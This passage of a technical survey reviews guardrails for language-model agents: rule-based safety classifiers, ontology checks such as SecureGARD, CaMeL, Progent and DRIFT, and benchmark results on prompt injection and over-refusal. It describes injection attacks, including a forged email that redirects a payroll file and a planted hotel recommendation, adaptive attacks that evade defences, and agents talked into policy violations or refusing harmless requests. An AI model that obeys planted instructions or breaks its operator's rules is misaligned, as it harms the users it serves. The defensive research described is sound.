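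Chatterji and colleagues had PL-Guard act on the strongest single rule, which avoids a related problem. The 16-predicate policy has eight rules for unsafe answers. If each independently had a 0.1 probability of holding, the chance that at least one held would be 57%, and software that acted on this combined probability would block the answer even though no single rule was likely to hold. R²-Guard lets weak signals accumulate, which helps it catch texts that are mildly suspicious in several ways. PL-Guard will miss such a text if no single rule reaches a probability of 0.5.

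In one PL-Guard test, the protected model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The grounding step scored the refusal at 0.867 and the harmless context at 0.621. Multiplying them gave a score of 0.539 for a needless refusal, and PL-Guard correctly recommended a helpful answer. If the context had scored 0.57, the product would have been 0.49 and PL-Guard would not have recommended overturning the refusal.

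The other prompt asked for someone else's official record. The model scored the request's harmfulness at 0.060 and the draft's at 0.107, so the probability of an unsafe answer was 0.006. PL-Guard kept the draft, which directed the user to the appropriate government office. XSTest classes the prompt as unsafe, so the result counted as a failure, although Chatterji and colleagues reasonably argue that such an answer may be harmless. The trace let them attribute the low scores to missing predicates about other people's records and the user's authority to see them, but only after the answer had gone out.

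### What the PL-Guard test leaves out

XSTest measures over-refusal and the handling of plainly unsafe requests. Each prompt is a single English question, and the unsafe ones are minimal edits of the safe ones. XSTest describes the unsafe prompts as a way to validate its findings on safe prompts and as "not themselves a comprehensive evaluation of model safety." None of the prompts is a jailbreak, so PL-Guard's 0.5% is not an attack success rate. The test does not show how far a determined user could lower a predicate's score, or what would happen over repeated attempts. The grounding model reads the user's own words, which gives an attacker a direct way to influence it.

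*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a 2026 paper on guardrails for agents, classes a guardrail as probabilistic if a language model still writes or applies its rules, and argues that such a guardrail cannot guarantee compliance. PL-Guard's ProbLog program is deterministic, but a language model supplies every fact the program uses.

Rule bases like these also have trouble expressing some policies. Kang and Li acknowledge that R²-Guard cannot handle rules about the order of events. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) consider weighted and probabilistic rules in general too limited for policies that count events, repeat a check on different parts of a conversation, or choose the next question according to an earlier answer. For example, scores for "complaint" and "fault" don't capture a support policy that requires a chatbot to call in a person once a customer has reported the same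 fault three times, unless the company has since fixed it.

Mazza and Levi's system keeps the narrow questions but combines the answers with Python code, which can count and branch. Before deployment, a strong language model looks for cases where the program departs from the written policy, and the developers' software revises both the questions and the code. Mazza and Levi report that their system had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared, on four tasks they assembled themselves. They acknowledge that the process offers no formal guarantee. In use, small language models answer the questions, so a request that misleads one of them can still change the verdict even though the code runs as written.

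## Checking an agent's actions against an ontology

In R²-Guard and PL-Guard, a model has to judge free text before any rule can apply. An agent's tool calls are easier to ground. SecureGARD, the guardrail from the earlier payroll example, checks each call against an ontology before the tool runs. Xiong and colleagues designed it to resist prompt injection, in which someone other than the user leaves text where the agent will read it.

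They see one weakness in rules that cover only one of several equivalent tools, and another in checks that can only allow or block. When a precondition is unconfirmed, such a check must either let the action through or end a task that the agent could have finished after one more lookup.

### From a tool call to an action class

SecureGARD translates a call into a record of the class of action, its effects, the roles of its arguments and the context, including whether the call belongs to the agent's plan and what the software has verified so far. An engineer who connects a new file-sharing program only has to put its tool in the right class for the existing requirements to apply to it.

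The rest of the check depends on this translation. If the software classified a tool that emails documents as one that reads them, it would not apply the rules about sharing to that tool. Xiong and colleagues do not report how often the translation is correct.

### Four relations and three verdicts

The TBox links classes of action to states of the world through four relations. The first and last examples below come from the payroll case, and the other two are invented.

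| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| requires | The state must hold before the action | Sending an email requires a verified recipient |
| establishes | The action, if successful, makes the state true | Creating a folder establishes that the folder exists |
| invalidates | The action, if successful, ends the state | Editing a contact's address invalidates its verification |
| observes | The action's structured result can show whether the state holds | A contact lookup observes whether a recipient is verified |

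Before using these relations, the software tests the action against what Xiong and colleagues call the execution boundary, a set of limits based on the user's request, the tools' capabilities and the sources of the arguments. These limits include the starting rule that ties any change to the user's goal or an approved revision of the plan. An action that crosses the boundary is forbidden.

For any other action *x*, the software works out which requirements are missing:

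*M* = Req(*x*) \ State(*A*)

Req(*x*) is the set of states the action requires, State(*A*) is the set of states the ABox records as verified, and the backslash means "without". If *M* is empty, the verdict is "ready" and the tool runs. Otherwise, the verdict is "waiting".

In the payroll case, the agent proposes to send the file to the address in the attacker's email, and the check runs as follows:

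1. The software classes the call as sending an email, so Req(*x*) = {verified recipient}.
2. The ABox contains no such fact about Dora and this address, and the email's forged claim cannot supply one. *M* is therefore {verified recipient}, and the call waits.
3. The software records the call and its missing requirement in a separate log of the task's progress, which the agent can consult.
4. The TBox shows that a contact lookup can observe the missing state. The agent proposes a lookup, which passes the same check and runs.
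5. The lookup returns Dora's real address, which differs from the one in the call.
6. The software checks the original call again and forbids it because of the conflict.

Even if the lookup had shown that the two addresses matched, the software would have checked the waiting call a second time before letting it run.

After each successful action, the software updates the ABox:

*A*new = (*A* \ Inv(*x*)) ∪ Est(*x*) ∪ Obs(*x*, *o*)

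The software adds the action's effects and whatever its structured output, *o*, confirms, and removes the states that the action invalidates. If the agent later edited Dora's contact entry, the invented rule in the table would remove her verification, and the agent would need a new lookup before its next email to her.

### Changing the rules offline

People rarely think of every requirement in advance, so Xiong and colleagues also built a process for adding rules. It runs before deployment and has five stages:

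1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks. The software discards failures caused by bad planning, broken tools or unreliable output, and keeps those that point to a gap in the ontology.
2. It reduces each remaining case to the class of action, the verified states before and after, and the result. Names, addresses and raw text are left out.
3. A program or a language model, GPT-4o, proposes new rules. It may use only the four relations and the existing vocabulary, and it needs evidence from at least two independent tasks.
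4. Other software tests each proposal. The new rule must correct the failures that prompted it, create no contradiction, preserve a list of protected conclusions and fit a separate set of validation tasks.
5. The software adopts the smallest change that passes and then freezes the TBox.

To propose a "requires" rule, such as "sending an email requires a verified recipient," GPT-4o must cite cases in which the action could not proceed without verification and matching cases in which it proceeded with verification.

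The process accepted 24 new rules. None of them could widen what an agent may do, because the process cannot change the execution boundary. Freezing the TBox also prevents attackers from teaching the agent a false rule after deployment.

### CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT

Xiong and colleagues compared SecureGARD with several other defences that restrict an agent's actions. Three of these defences have been tested widely, and none of the three uses an ontology.

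CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. One language model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a Python program. A second model reads emails and web pages, and its output can fill in a value in the program but cannot add a step. An attacker might still supply a harmful value, such as a false address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the software running the program therefore tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and uses this record to allow or deny each tool call.

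*Progent* (2025) describes a system of rules that allow or forbid particular tools and arguments. A language model can write the rules from the user's request and revise them during the task, and ordinary software enforces them. The revisions can depend on what the tools return, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output could lead to looser rules. It also warns that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules.

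*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a plan but allows departures from it. A planning model lists the expected tool calls and the conditions on their arguments. If the agent proposes an unlisted call that only reads data, the software allows it. If the call would change data or contact someone outside, another model decides whether it fits the user's intent. DRIFT also uses a model to remove suspicious instructions from tool results. This addresses attacks that need no tool call, such as a planted instruction to recommend a certain hotel in the final answer. SecureGARD's verdicts could not stop such an attack because they apply only to tool calls.

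DRIFT uses a language model to approve unplanned actions, whereas SecureGARD applies fixed rules to the translated call and the verified facts. Persuasive text therefore cannot change how SecureGARD applies its rules, although it might affect the inputs to those rules.

### Results on three benchmarks

Xiong and colleagues used three collections of simulated tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks set in an office workspace, a bank, the messaging service Slack and a travel agency. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has shorter tasks in ten settings.

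*AgentDyn* is the hardest of the three. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote its 60 tasks after noticing that an agent could plan 91 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks completely in advance, so a defence could do well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan. Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to change its plan and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

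In this table, the first figure in each pair is the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the second is the attack success rate. All figures are percentages from Xiong and colleagues' own runs.

| Model | Defence | AgentDojo | ASB | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 67.4 / 27.3 | 51.7 / 49.1 | 46.7 / 50.0 |
| | Progent | 45.3 / 10.3 | 25.5 / 15.8 | 6.7 / 10.3 |
| | DRIFT | 57.3 / 2.3 | 26.5 / 4.7 | 18.3 / 3.1 |
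| | CaMeL | 30.3 / 0.7 | not run | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| | SecureGARD | 58.8 / 0.0 | 34.8 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | None | 87.3 / 2.8 | 23.7 / 10.5 | 73.3 / 2.2 |
| | Progent | 67.3 / 2.5 | 20.0 / 0.5 | 15.0 / 0.2 |
| | DRIFT | 65.7 / 0.4 | 29.3 / 2.3 | 11.7 / 0.0 |
| | CaMeL | 29.1 / 0.0 | not run | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| | SecureGARD | 61.4 / 0.0 | 35.3 / 0.0 | 26.7 / 0.0 |

No attack succeeded against SecureGARD in any of the six settings, while between 2.2% and 50.0% succeeded against an undefended agent. On AgentDojo, the researchers also repeated the GPT-4o-mini test with four random seeds and tried five models, and again no attack succeeded. One run of the GPT-4o-mini test contained 477 attacks. If their outcomes were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6% for attacks of this kind.

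Agents using SecureGARD completed far fewer tasks in ordinary use. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the share of tasks completed fell from 87.3% to 61.4% on AgentDojo and from 73.3% to 26.7% on AgentDyn, or from 44 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks to 16. The attacks SecureGARD stopped had succeeded only 2.2% of the time without it. An operator might accept that tradeoff for an agent that makes payments, where one successful attack could be very expensive, but probably not for one that sorts a calendar.

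The trade-off looks better for GPT-4o-mini, which is much easier to mislead. Under AgentDojo's attacks, it completed 37.3% of its users' tasks without a defence and 61.6% with SecureGARD, presumably because the planted instructions distracted it less often. On ASB, Qwen3.8-Flash also completed more ordinary tasks with SecureGARD than without any defence.

On AgentDojo, Qwen3.8-Flash completed more ordinary tasks with Progent or DRIFT than with SecureGARD, and attacks against DRIFT succeeded only 0.4% of the time.

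CaMeL's results vary a good deal depending on who reports them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes its performance loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, but in Xiong and colleagues' runs it cut the share of completed tasks by more than half for both models. Differences in models and settings could explain the discrepancy, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's system than their own.

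However, two teams' results on AgentDyn agree. Li and colleagues tested CaMeL with four other models, and it completed none of the tasks because a program written in advance cannot respond to what the agent finds later. They also report that Progent struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its mistakes built up until it had blocked almost everything useful. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of ordinary tasks without a defence, 30.0% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. Hao Li is first author on both the AgentDyn and DRIFT papers, so his team had no obvious reason to make DRIFT look bad.

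The AgentDojo scores appear to include tasks that helped shape the ontology, which favours SecureGARD. Xiong and colleagues used 40% of AgentDojo's tasks to learn new rules and 10% to validate them, but their results cover all 97 tasks. The ASB and AgentDyn scores are better evidence because the researchers froze the ontology before using either benchmark.

### What stopped the attacks

A result of zero does not show which part of SecureGARD was responsible. Xiong and colleagues traced what happened in the 477 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o-mini:

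| Event | Runs |
|---|---|
| Software altered at least one tool result before the agent read it | 421 |
| The agent proposed an action in line with the attack | 38 |
| The ontology check rejected or delayed such an action | 13 |
| Such an action ran | 26 |
| The attack achieved its goal | 0 |

SecureGARD cleans tool results before the agent, the translation step or the ABox can use them, and it did so in 88% of these runs. Without any defence, about 130 attacks succeeded (27.3%). With SecureGARD, the agent proposed an attack-aligned action in only 38 runs. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent proposing fewer attack-aligned actions for the ontology check to evaluate, and the cleaning is the most likely cause.

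The check also let through more than it stopped. In 26 of the 38 runs, an attack-aligned action passed the check and the tool ran. None of these actions completed the attacker's goal as the benchmark defines it, and Xiong and colleagues do not explain why. An action that falls short of the goal could still have effects the user did not want.

They also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the rule tying actions to the user's goal, attack success rose to 1.7%, or 8 of the 477 attacks. Without reasoning over verified facts, it rose to 0.21%, or one attack. They didn't test the system without the cleaning or the cleaning alone, and either experiment would have shown how much security the ontology adds.

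The learned rules' contribution is clearer on ASB. With GPT-4o-mini, the starting ontology, which has none of the 24 learned rules, had an attack success rate of 4.3%, close to DRIFT's 4.7%. Adding the learned rules reduced this to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%. The rest of the system stopped far more attacks, having already cut the success rate from 49.1% to 4.3%.

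The agent's usefulness depended more on the ontology than on the chance to recover from a "waiting" verdict. Removing the shared classes of action reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed by 34.1 percentage points. Removing the chance to recover reduced it by 8.3 points, and attack success stayed at zero. The second result supports the argument for a third verdict, since delaying an action to look for evidence saved tasks that a refusal would have ended.

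All these tests used the benchmarks' standard attacks. AgentDyn's default attack presents the planted instruction as an important message, and Li and colleagues suspect that developers have already trained many newer models on it. They call their attacks relatively weak against the latest models, which may be one reason Qwen3.8-Flash resisted almost all of them unaided. SecureGARD's appendix contains no adaptive attack either. This omission matters because Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that adaptive attacks regained some success against four of five defences that had almost completely stopped fixed ones. The exception was Progent. An adaptive test of SecureGARD would need to target the cleaning step, but the paper does not explain how the software decides what to alter.

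### How many safety requirements fixed rules can express

SecureGARD's rules specify what must be true before an action. Organisations have many other requirements, some of which may be impossible to write as fixed rules. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University measured this in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*.

They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven stated requirements precisely enough to check whether an agent had met them.

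The team chose two of the seven: τ²-Bench, which covers an airline's customer service, and CAR-bench, which covers a voice assistant in a car. They added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records, to include a field with higher stakes. That benchmark had no suitable policy, so they had language models write one, partly through an automated hazard analysis.

They then checked by hand whether any of six kinds of fixed rule could enforce each requirement. Such rules could enforce 42 of 51 airline requirements, 17 of 18 car requirements and 34 of 57 medical ones, or 93 of 126 (74%) overall. Without the medical policy, which no hospital wrote, the share would be 86%. All the requirements come from benchmarks, so the share in a working business could differ.

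Simple checks covered 95% of the enforceable requirements. These were checks on a tool's inputs, such as whether a ticket belongs to the person asking to cancel it, along with fixed formats, fixed replies and required user confirmation. Only five requirements needed rules about the order of events or the flow of information. Few of these checks would need an ontology, and many could be ordinary `if` statements in the tool's code.

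Most of the remaining 33 requirements were about tone, not making things up, the order of the conversation, or common sense. Under one airline rule, the agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program cannot reliably decide what counts as asking. A program could enforce a stricter rule that blocks compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but that would turn away many customers with a fair claim.

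The team also tested agents with and without the rules. The agent's prompt contained the full policy in both conditions. This table shows violations of requirements that the rules could enforce.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, without rules | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
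| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the rules, violations fell to zero by design, because the same rules both defined and blocked them. The task-completion results are more informative. The agents did no worse in any of the tests, and their gains were statistically significant in the car and medical tests, though the two airline gains were not. The researchers suggest that agents can use the error message from a blocked call to see what was wrong and try again. SecureGARD's "waiting" verdict works in much the same way.

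Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and SecureGARD's losses on AgentDyn, though nobody has tested both approaches on the same tasks. An airline's agent has a short list of tools, and its designers can list the prohibited actions. An AgentDyn task may require a step that the user never mentioned, and SecureGARD has to establish that the step serves the user's goal before allowing it. The Carnegie Mellon tests also did not include planted instructions. In the hostile version of the medical test, the simulated user tried to talk the agent into a violation and, without the rules, succeeded in 62% of runs.

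### Building the rules into the tools

In the medical test, the design of the tools also affected how often the agent committed violations, even before any rules were added. Violations occurred in 39% of runs when the agent had two general tools for sending web requests, and in 23% when it had eight tools with specific purposes.

Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, generate tools from an ontology and build the check into the tools themselves. The agent can add to or change the knowledge graph it is building only through these tools. In SecureGARD, by contrast, a separate program inspects a call before the tool runs.

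Their agents read chemistry papers and record how researchers made a family of cage-like molecules. A language model first turns the ontology into Python functions. Formal rules in the ontology, such as which units a temperature may have, become binding checks in the code. Explanatory comments, such as what counts as a separate step in a procedure, become advisory instructions in the prompt.

In one example, a paper says that a mixture was heated at 120 C. The agent calls the temperature tool with the unit "C", and the tool rejects the call because the ontology permits only "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The error message lists both units. The agent tries again with "degree Celsius", and the tool adds the temperature to the graph.

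Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 30 papers in which people had labelled 6,705 items by hand. Its overall F1 score was 0.826. When they removed the checks and their error messages, F1 for the steps of each procedure fell from 0.843 to 0.572, mainly because the agent left more records incomplete. F1 for the other three kinds of information fell by at most 0.012.

The checks do more to improve a record's form than to ensure its accuracy. Even with them, about 17% of the details the system recorded about procedural steps were wrong. If the agent misread 120 degrees as 210, the tool would accept the number because both are valid temperatures. A language model wrote the checks, so a mistake in writing them could leave a rule out of the tool.

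Zhou and colleagues worked with one field of chemistry and did not test security, but the same design could help against prompt injection. For instance, a payment tool could accept only payees from a verified list, so planted text could not make it pay a stranger. This protection would disappear if the agent also had a general tool, such as a command line, that could reach the same bank account.

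## Measuring how often an ontology check is right

When an ontology check rejects an agent's work, the agent usually revises it, which helps only if the check was right. The agent tests described so far mostly scored whole systems by how many tasks they completed and how many attacks they stopped. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) tested the checks themselves in *What Does an Ontology Catch?* They had language models answer questions about UniProt, a public graph of proteins, and compared each check's verdict with a correct answer fixed in advance.

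The models answered by writing queries in SPARQL, the standard language for searching such graphs. A SPARQL query consists largely of triples with blanks to fill. For example, (?, capital of, Chile) returns Santiago. A query can run without an error and still answer a different question than the user asked. An ontology check looks for signs of this by testing whether the query fits the ontology's rules, called axioms.

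### Turning axioms into checks

Four kinds of check matter most in the study:

- A domain check tests a relation's subject. If only people have birth dates, the subject of "birth date" must be a person.
- A range check tests the object. The object of "birthplace" must be a place.
- A disjointness check looks for something that would have to belong to two classes with no common members, such as people and cities.
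- A declaration check requires the ontology to list every class and relation that the query uses.

Orzechowski and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with a small invented ontology that contains the axioms above but does not declare the relation "population". The data lists Dublin as a city.

| Question | What the query asks for | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Flagged, because a city cannot have a birth date | Caught error |
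| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Flagged, because "population" is undeclared | False alarm |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | Passed, because every type fits | Missed error |

The first query would also have returned nothing, so the agent could have noticed the mistake without an ontology. But the third returns a believable list of names.

The checker applies the axioms under a closed-world assumption. If the data gives a birth date for someone it lists only as an author, the checker flags the missing type "person" as a violation, whereas an open-world reasoner would infer that the author is also a person. If the data gives no type at all, the checker returns "unknown" and does not flag the answer.

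### The design of the study

The researchers compared ontologies from three sources. The curated ontology was the one UniProt publishes, unchanged. Software built the data-derived ontology by recording which classes and relations occur together in the graph at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the others from a summary of the data. For three of these, the researchers masked the summary by replacing its names with meaningless ones, which made it harder for the model to reproduce UniProt's ontology from memory.

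Seven models, two from Anthropic and five with open weights, each answered 210 questions three times. The questions ranged from simple lookups to ones that combined several relations, filters and counts. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that the software could check.

Real errors are unevenly spread, so the researchers also made artificial errors by changing one thing in a correct query. This produced 9,753 errors that changed the answer. They used 3,630 correct queries to measure false alarms.

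Before running any test question, the researchers recorded their main claims, the statistical tests and the smallest differences they would count as meaningful. The tests confirmed two claims about false alarms on the correct queries, both for UniProt alone. With every question weighted equally, the curated ontology's false-alarm rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than the data-derived ontology's and 15.7 points higher than the average for the masked ontologies. The claims recorded in advance did not cover the models' own answers, so those results are exploratory.

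### Results on real answers

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| Masked LLM-generated ontologies | 5.0% | 1.8% | about 34% |
| LLM judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% |
| Flag if the query returns nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% |

The curated ontology flagged roughly 99 of 524 wrong answers and 480 of 2,859 right ones, so 17.1% of its flags were correct. Flags placed at random would be correct about 15.5% of the time, because that is the share of checked answers that were wrong. The difference of 1.6 points has a 95% interval from −2.3 to 6.3, so the check may have been no better than chance.

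The results for individual models are even less favourable. For four of the seven models, the curated check flagged a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 17.4% of right answers and 7.1% of wrong ones, although Sonnet gave fewer than 30 wrong answers. The check did best with Gemma, one of the weakest models, flagging 30.2% of its wrong answers and 19.2% of its right ones.

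Flags from the data-derived and masked ontologies were more reliable but rare, and each ontology missed more than 90% of wrong answers. Opus wrote three ontologies from the unmasked summary using the same instructions, but their results varied widely. Two caught less than 9% of wrong answers. The third caught 43.4% but also flagged 24.3% of right ones. Two open-weight models wrote ontologies that flagged about 60% of correct queries on average, so a developer would need to test such an ontology before relying on it.

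Orzechowski and colleagues compare these rates with Google's standard for tools that look for faults in code, which requires that fewer than 10% of flags be false alarms. With the curated ontology, 83% of flags were false alarms. The standard is hard to meet when most answers are right, as the medical check's figures showed. The comparison with random flags takes this into account.

### What happened when agents tried again

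A false alarm does little harm if the agent reconsiders and keeps its answer. To measure how flags affected answers, the researchers gave the agent one more attempt after each flag, with a message naming the axiom and the part of the query that violated it. After flags from the curated ontology, agents corrected 28 wrong answers and changed 5 right ones to wrong ones. The net gain of 23 answers is about 0.7% of those checked. A typical retry used about 66,000 tokens.

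The explanation in the message may have contributed little. When the researchers replaced it with a plain request to re-check the answer, agents corrected about 20 wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one. The registered test found no reliable difference between the messages, and the interval for the effect extended only about three points per flagged answer in either direction.

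The LLM judge in this test was the agent's own model, which read the question, query, results and answer. It caught more than twice as many wrong answers as the curated ontology, at a similar false-alarm rate. But after it flagged answers, agents corrected 40 wrong ones and made 83 right ones wrong, so the system would have been more accurate without the judge. One possible reason is that agents find it harder to dismiss a fluent objection to their reading of a question than a complaint about an undeclared relation.

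Judges also differ widely in how readily they call a query defective. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), the share of correct graph queries that a model called defective ranged from 0% to 47%, though each model judged only 15 correct queries.

Researchers have seen the same damage with SQL, the language of ordinary databases. In *ErrorLLM*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that only about 3% of wrong SQL queries caused an execution error, so a system that waits for error messages misses nearly all of them. Adding a step in which the model reviews its own queries lowered a strong existing system's accuracy on a standard benchmark from 71.4% to 61.3%, because the model "corrected" queries that were already right. Their own method, which trains a separate model to detect specific kinds of error, raised accuracy slightly,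 to 72.3%.

An ontology can also go in the agent's prompt, as the triples did in the advisory guardrails. In the UniProt tests, agents were 2.1 points more accurate with the data-derived ontology in the prompt than with the curated one, and the registered test confirmed this difference. But when the curated ontology was used in both the prompt and the check, the check's catch rate was 14.3 points lower than when the prompt contained the data-derived ontology. This is probably because an agent that has read the rules makes fewer mistakes that break them, and its remaining mistakes pass the check.

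Orzechowski and colleagues expect developers to put the data-derived ontology in the prompt and use the curated one as the check. With this setup, the retry raised accuracy on UniProt by 1.0 point across the seven models. On a company's graph, it lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.8, by 3.8 points.

### Errors in which every type fits

The artificial faults help explain why the checks miss so much. The percentages in this table are shares of each class.

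| Change to the query | Number | Returned nothing | Curated flagged | Data-derived flagged | Masked flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name for a class, relation or entity | 2,986 | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Swap for something of a different type | 6,413 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| Swap of one entity for another of the same type | 1,554 | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Change of meaning that keeps the query's form | 245 | 41.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
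| None (correct query) | 3,630 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 9.7% | 1.2–1.3% |

The same-type swaps are not part of the 9,753 faults, and the other three classes add up to slightly less than that total.

None of the three kinds of ontology caught any of the 245 changes of meaning. These faults included counting only distinct results instead of all results, or taking the largest value instead of the smallest. Suppose a user asks how many times the graph records a certain kind of protein in a species. The correct query counts every triple of the form (protein, found in, species), which might give 500. The faulty query counts only the distinct species in those triples, which might give 12. Both queries pass the check because they use a declared relation with a protein as subject and a species as object, and the check examines those types but not the counting.

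More importantly, the check doesn't use the user's question, so it can test whether a query makes sense in the ontology but not whether it is the query the user needed. The LLM judge does use the question, and it caught all 41 changes of meaning in the queries it was given.

One of the unmasked LLM-generated ontologies flagged 25.7% of the changes of meaning, but it also flagged 29.4% of correct queries. A change to the counting doesn't alter the triples, so an ontology that flags the triples in a correct query will also flag the faulty version. It therefore probably flagged many of the wrong queries for reasons unrelated to their errors.

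The most effective method overall on the artificial faults was to flag every query that returned nothing, which requires no ontology. It caught 79.2% of the 9,753 faults with no false alarms, compared with 60.1% for the curated ontology and 75.6% for the data-derived one. On real answers, it caught only 2.5% of errors, because nearly all the agents' wrong queries returned plausible results. The agents could run queries before answering, so they had presumably noticed and fixed most of those that came back empty.

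The data-derived ontology had two advantages in this comparison. Software had built it from the graph used in the test, so it could not reject any combination that occurs there at least five times. The researchers also used its record of which classes and relations occur together to generate the type swaps, so nearly all the swaps were combinations absent from the data. The curated ontology trailed by 22.3 points on type swaps overall, but by only 1.3 points on swaps between closely related items, and the interval for that smaller gap includes zero.

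The 245 faults isolate one kind of error that the check misses, but they are not typical of the errors agents make. Two annotators examined 64 wrong answers, from UniProt and three other graphs, that no check had flagged. They agreed that 21 followed a wrong path through the graph and 13 used a wrong filter or scope, but did not agree that any contained a counting error. Almost none of the 64 broke a rule that this kind of check could enforce, even with a perfect ontology. The models made all these errors while trying to answer correctly. Someone who wanted a false answer to pass could deliberately choose a well-formed one, but the study did not test that.

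### Why right answers failed

By switching on the checks one layer at a time, the researchers found where the curated ontology's false alarms came from:

| Checks in use | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Class membership only | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Plus domain and range | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Plus disjointness | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Plus declaration | 18.9% | 16.8% |

Domain and range checks flagged right and wrong answers at about the same rate. Disjointness checks made no difference. Declaration checks added about as many false alarms as domain and range checks did, but more than twice as many correct flags, because a model that invents a relation usually gives it a name that isn't in the ontology.

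The annotators also examined 32 right answers that the curated checks had flagged on the four graphs, and confirmed that all were right. They agreed that 17 of these false alarms came from an undeclared term and 11 from a closed-world reading. The medical check similarly rejected true claims when its graph lacked the triple. Here the fact is in the graph and the query finds it, but the ontology does not include the relation the fact uses.

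Such gaps can affect a large share of a graph. The curated ontology for Rhea, a graph of biochemical reactions, leaves out four relations that the data uses between 15,032 and 90,295 times each. On Rhea, the curated check flagged 63.0% of Sonnet's right answers. UniProt's ontology contradicts its own data in places. For example, it defines the values of one property as decimal numbers, but all 139 values are integers.

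On a private graph with nearly a billion triples, the check flagged between 56% and 73% of correct answers, depending on the model. This was mostly a naming problem, since about 94% of the triples used a different identifier from the ontology's. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms to the names in the data, the range rose to between 70% and 85%, perhaps because axioms that had previously matched nothing now applied.

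When an ontology and its data disagree, either may be wrong. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, counted about 10 million disjointness violations in the volunteer-edited graph. They traced these to 14,480 "culprits", the most general classes that belong to two supposedly disjoint ones. Of these, 10,656 came from the entry for "gene", which editors had used for both a sequence of information and a physical molecule. Wikidata classed the first as abstract and the second as concrete, and declared the two categories disjoint. Correcting the entry would remove all 10,656 culprits. In other cases the axiom was wrong. Wikidata declared land, water, air and space vehicles disjoint, although a seaplane is both a water vehicle and an air vehicle.

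An ontology check can reject correct records even when experts have curated them. The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do, includes rules about which organisms can have a given function. Tawfiq, Kulmanov and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations*, applied these rules to curated records for six well-studied bacteria and found violations in four. Some violations were mistakes in the records. Another came from a rule that limits one way of regulating genes to viruses, although biologists have also found it in the bacterium *E. coli*. In other cases, the records correctly described what a bacterium's proteins do inside an infected host, but the rules treated those functions as the bacterium's own. A guardrail that enforced the rules would have caught the mistakes but also rejected the correct records.

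### An earlier check that raised accuracy

The main evidence for ontology checks comes from Allemang and Sequeda's *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024). Their Ontology-based Query Check also tests domains, ranges and undeclared relations. They used it on GPT-4's answers to questions about an insurance company's data.

In one example, the user asks for all the policies an agent has sold. In the ontology, the relation "sold by agent" runs from a policy to an agent, but GPT-4 reverses it in the query. This breaks the domain rule because an agent appears where a policy should be, and the software describes the error in a sentence. GPT-4 then rewrites the query, and the software checks it again. After three failed repairs, the system tells the user that it does not know the answer.

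Allemang and Sequeda report that accuracy rose from 42.9% on the first attempt to 72.6% with repairs. Another 8% of answers were "unknown", which left 19.4% wrong. The gain was largest for simple questions about complicated parts of the database, where accuracy rose from 17.2% to 76.3%.

The starting figure of 42.9% makes the improvement look larger than it was, because it counts a correct query as a failure if the check flagged it. In the researchers' earlier study, GPT-4 scored 54.2% with the same prompt and no check, which puts the gain at about 18 points instead of 30. The paper does not report the check's false-alarm rate, but if GPT-4 wrote equally good queries in both studies, the difference between 54.2% and 42.9% suggests that the check flagged about a fifth of the correct ones.

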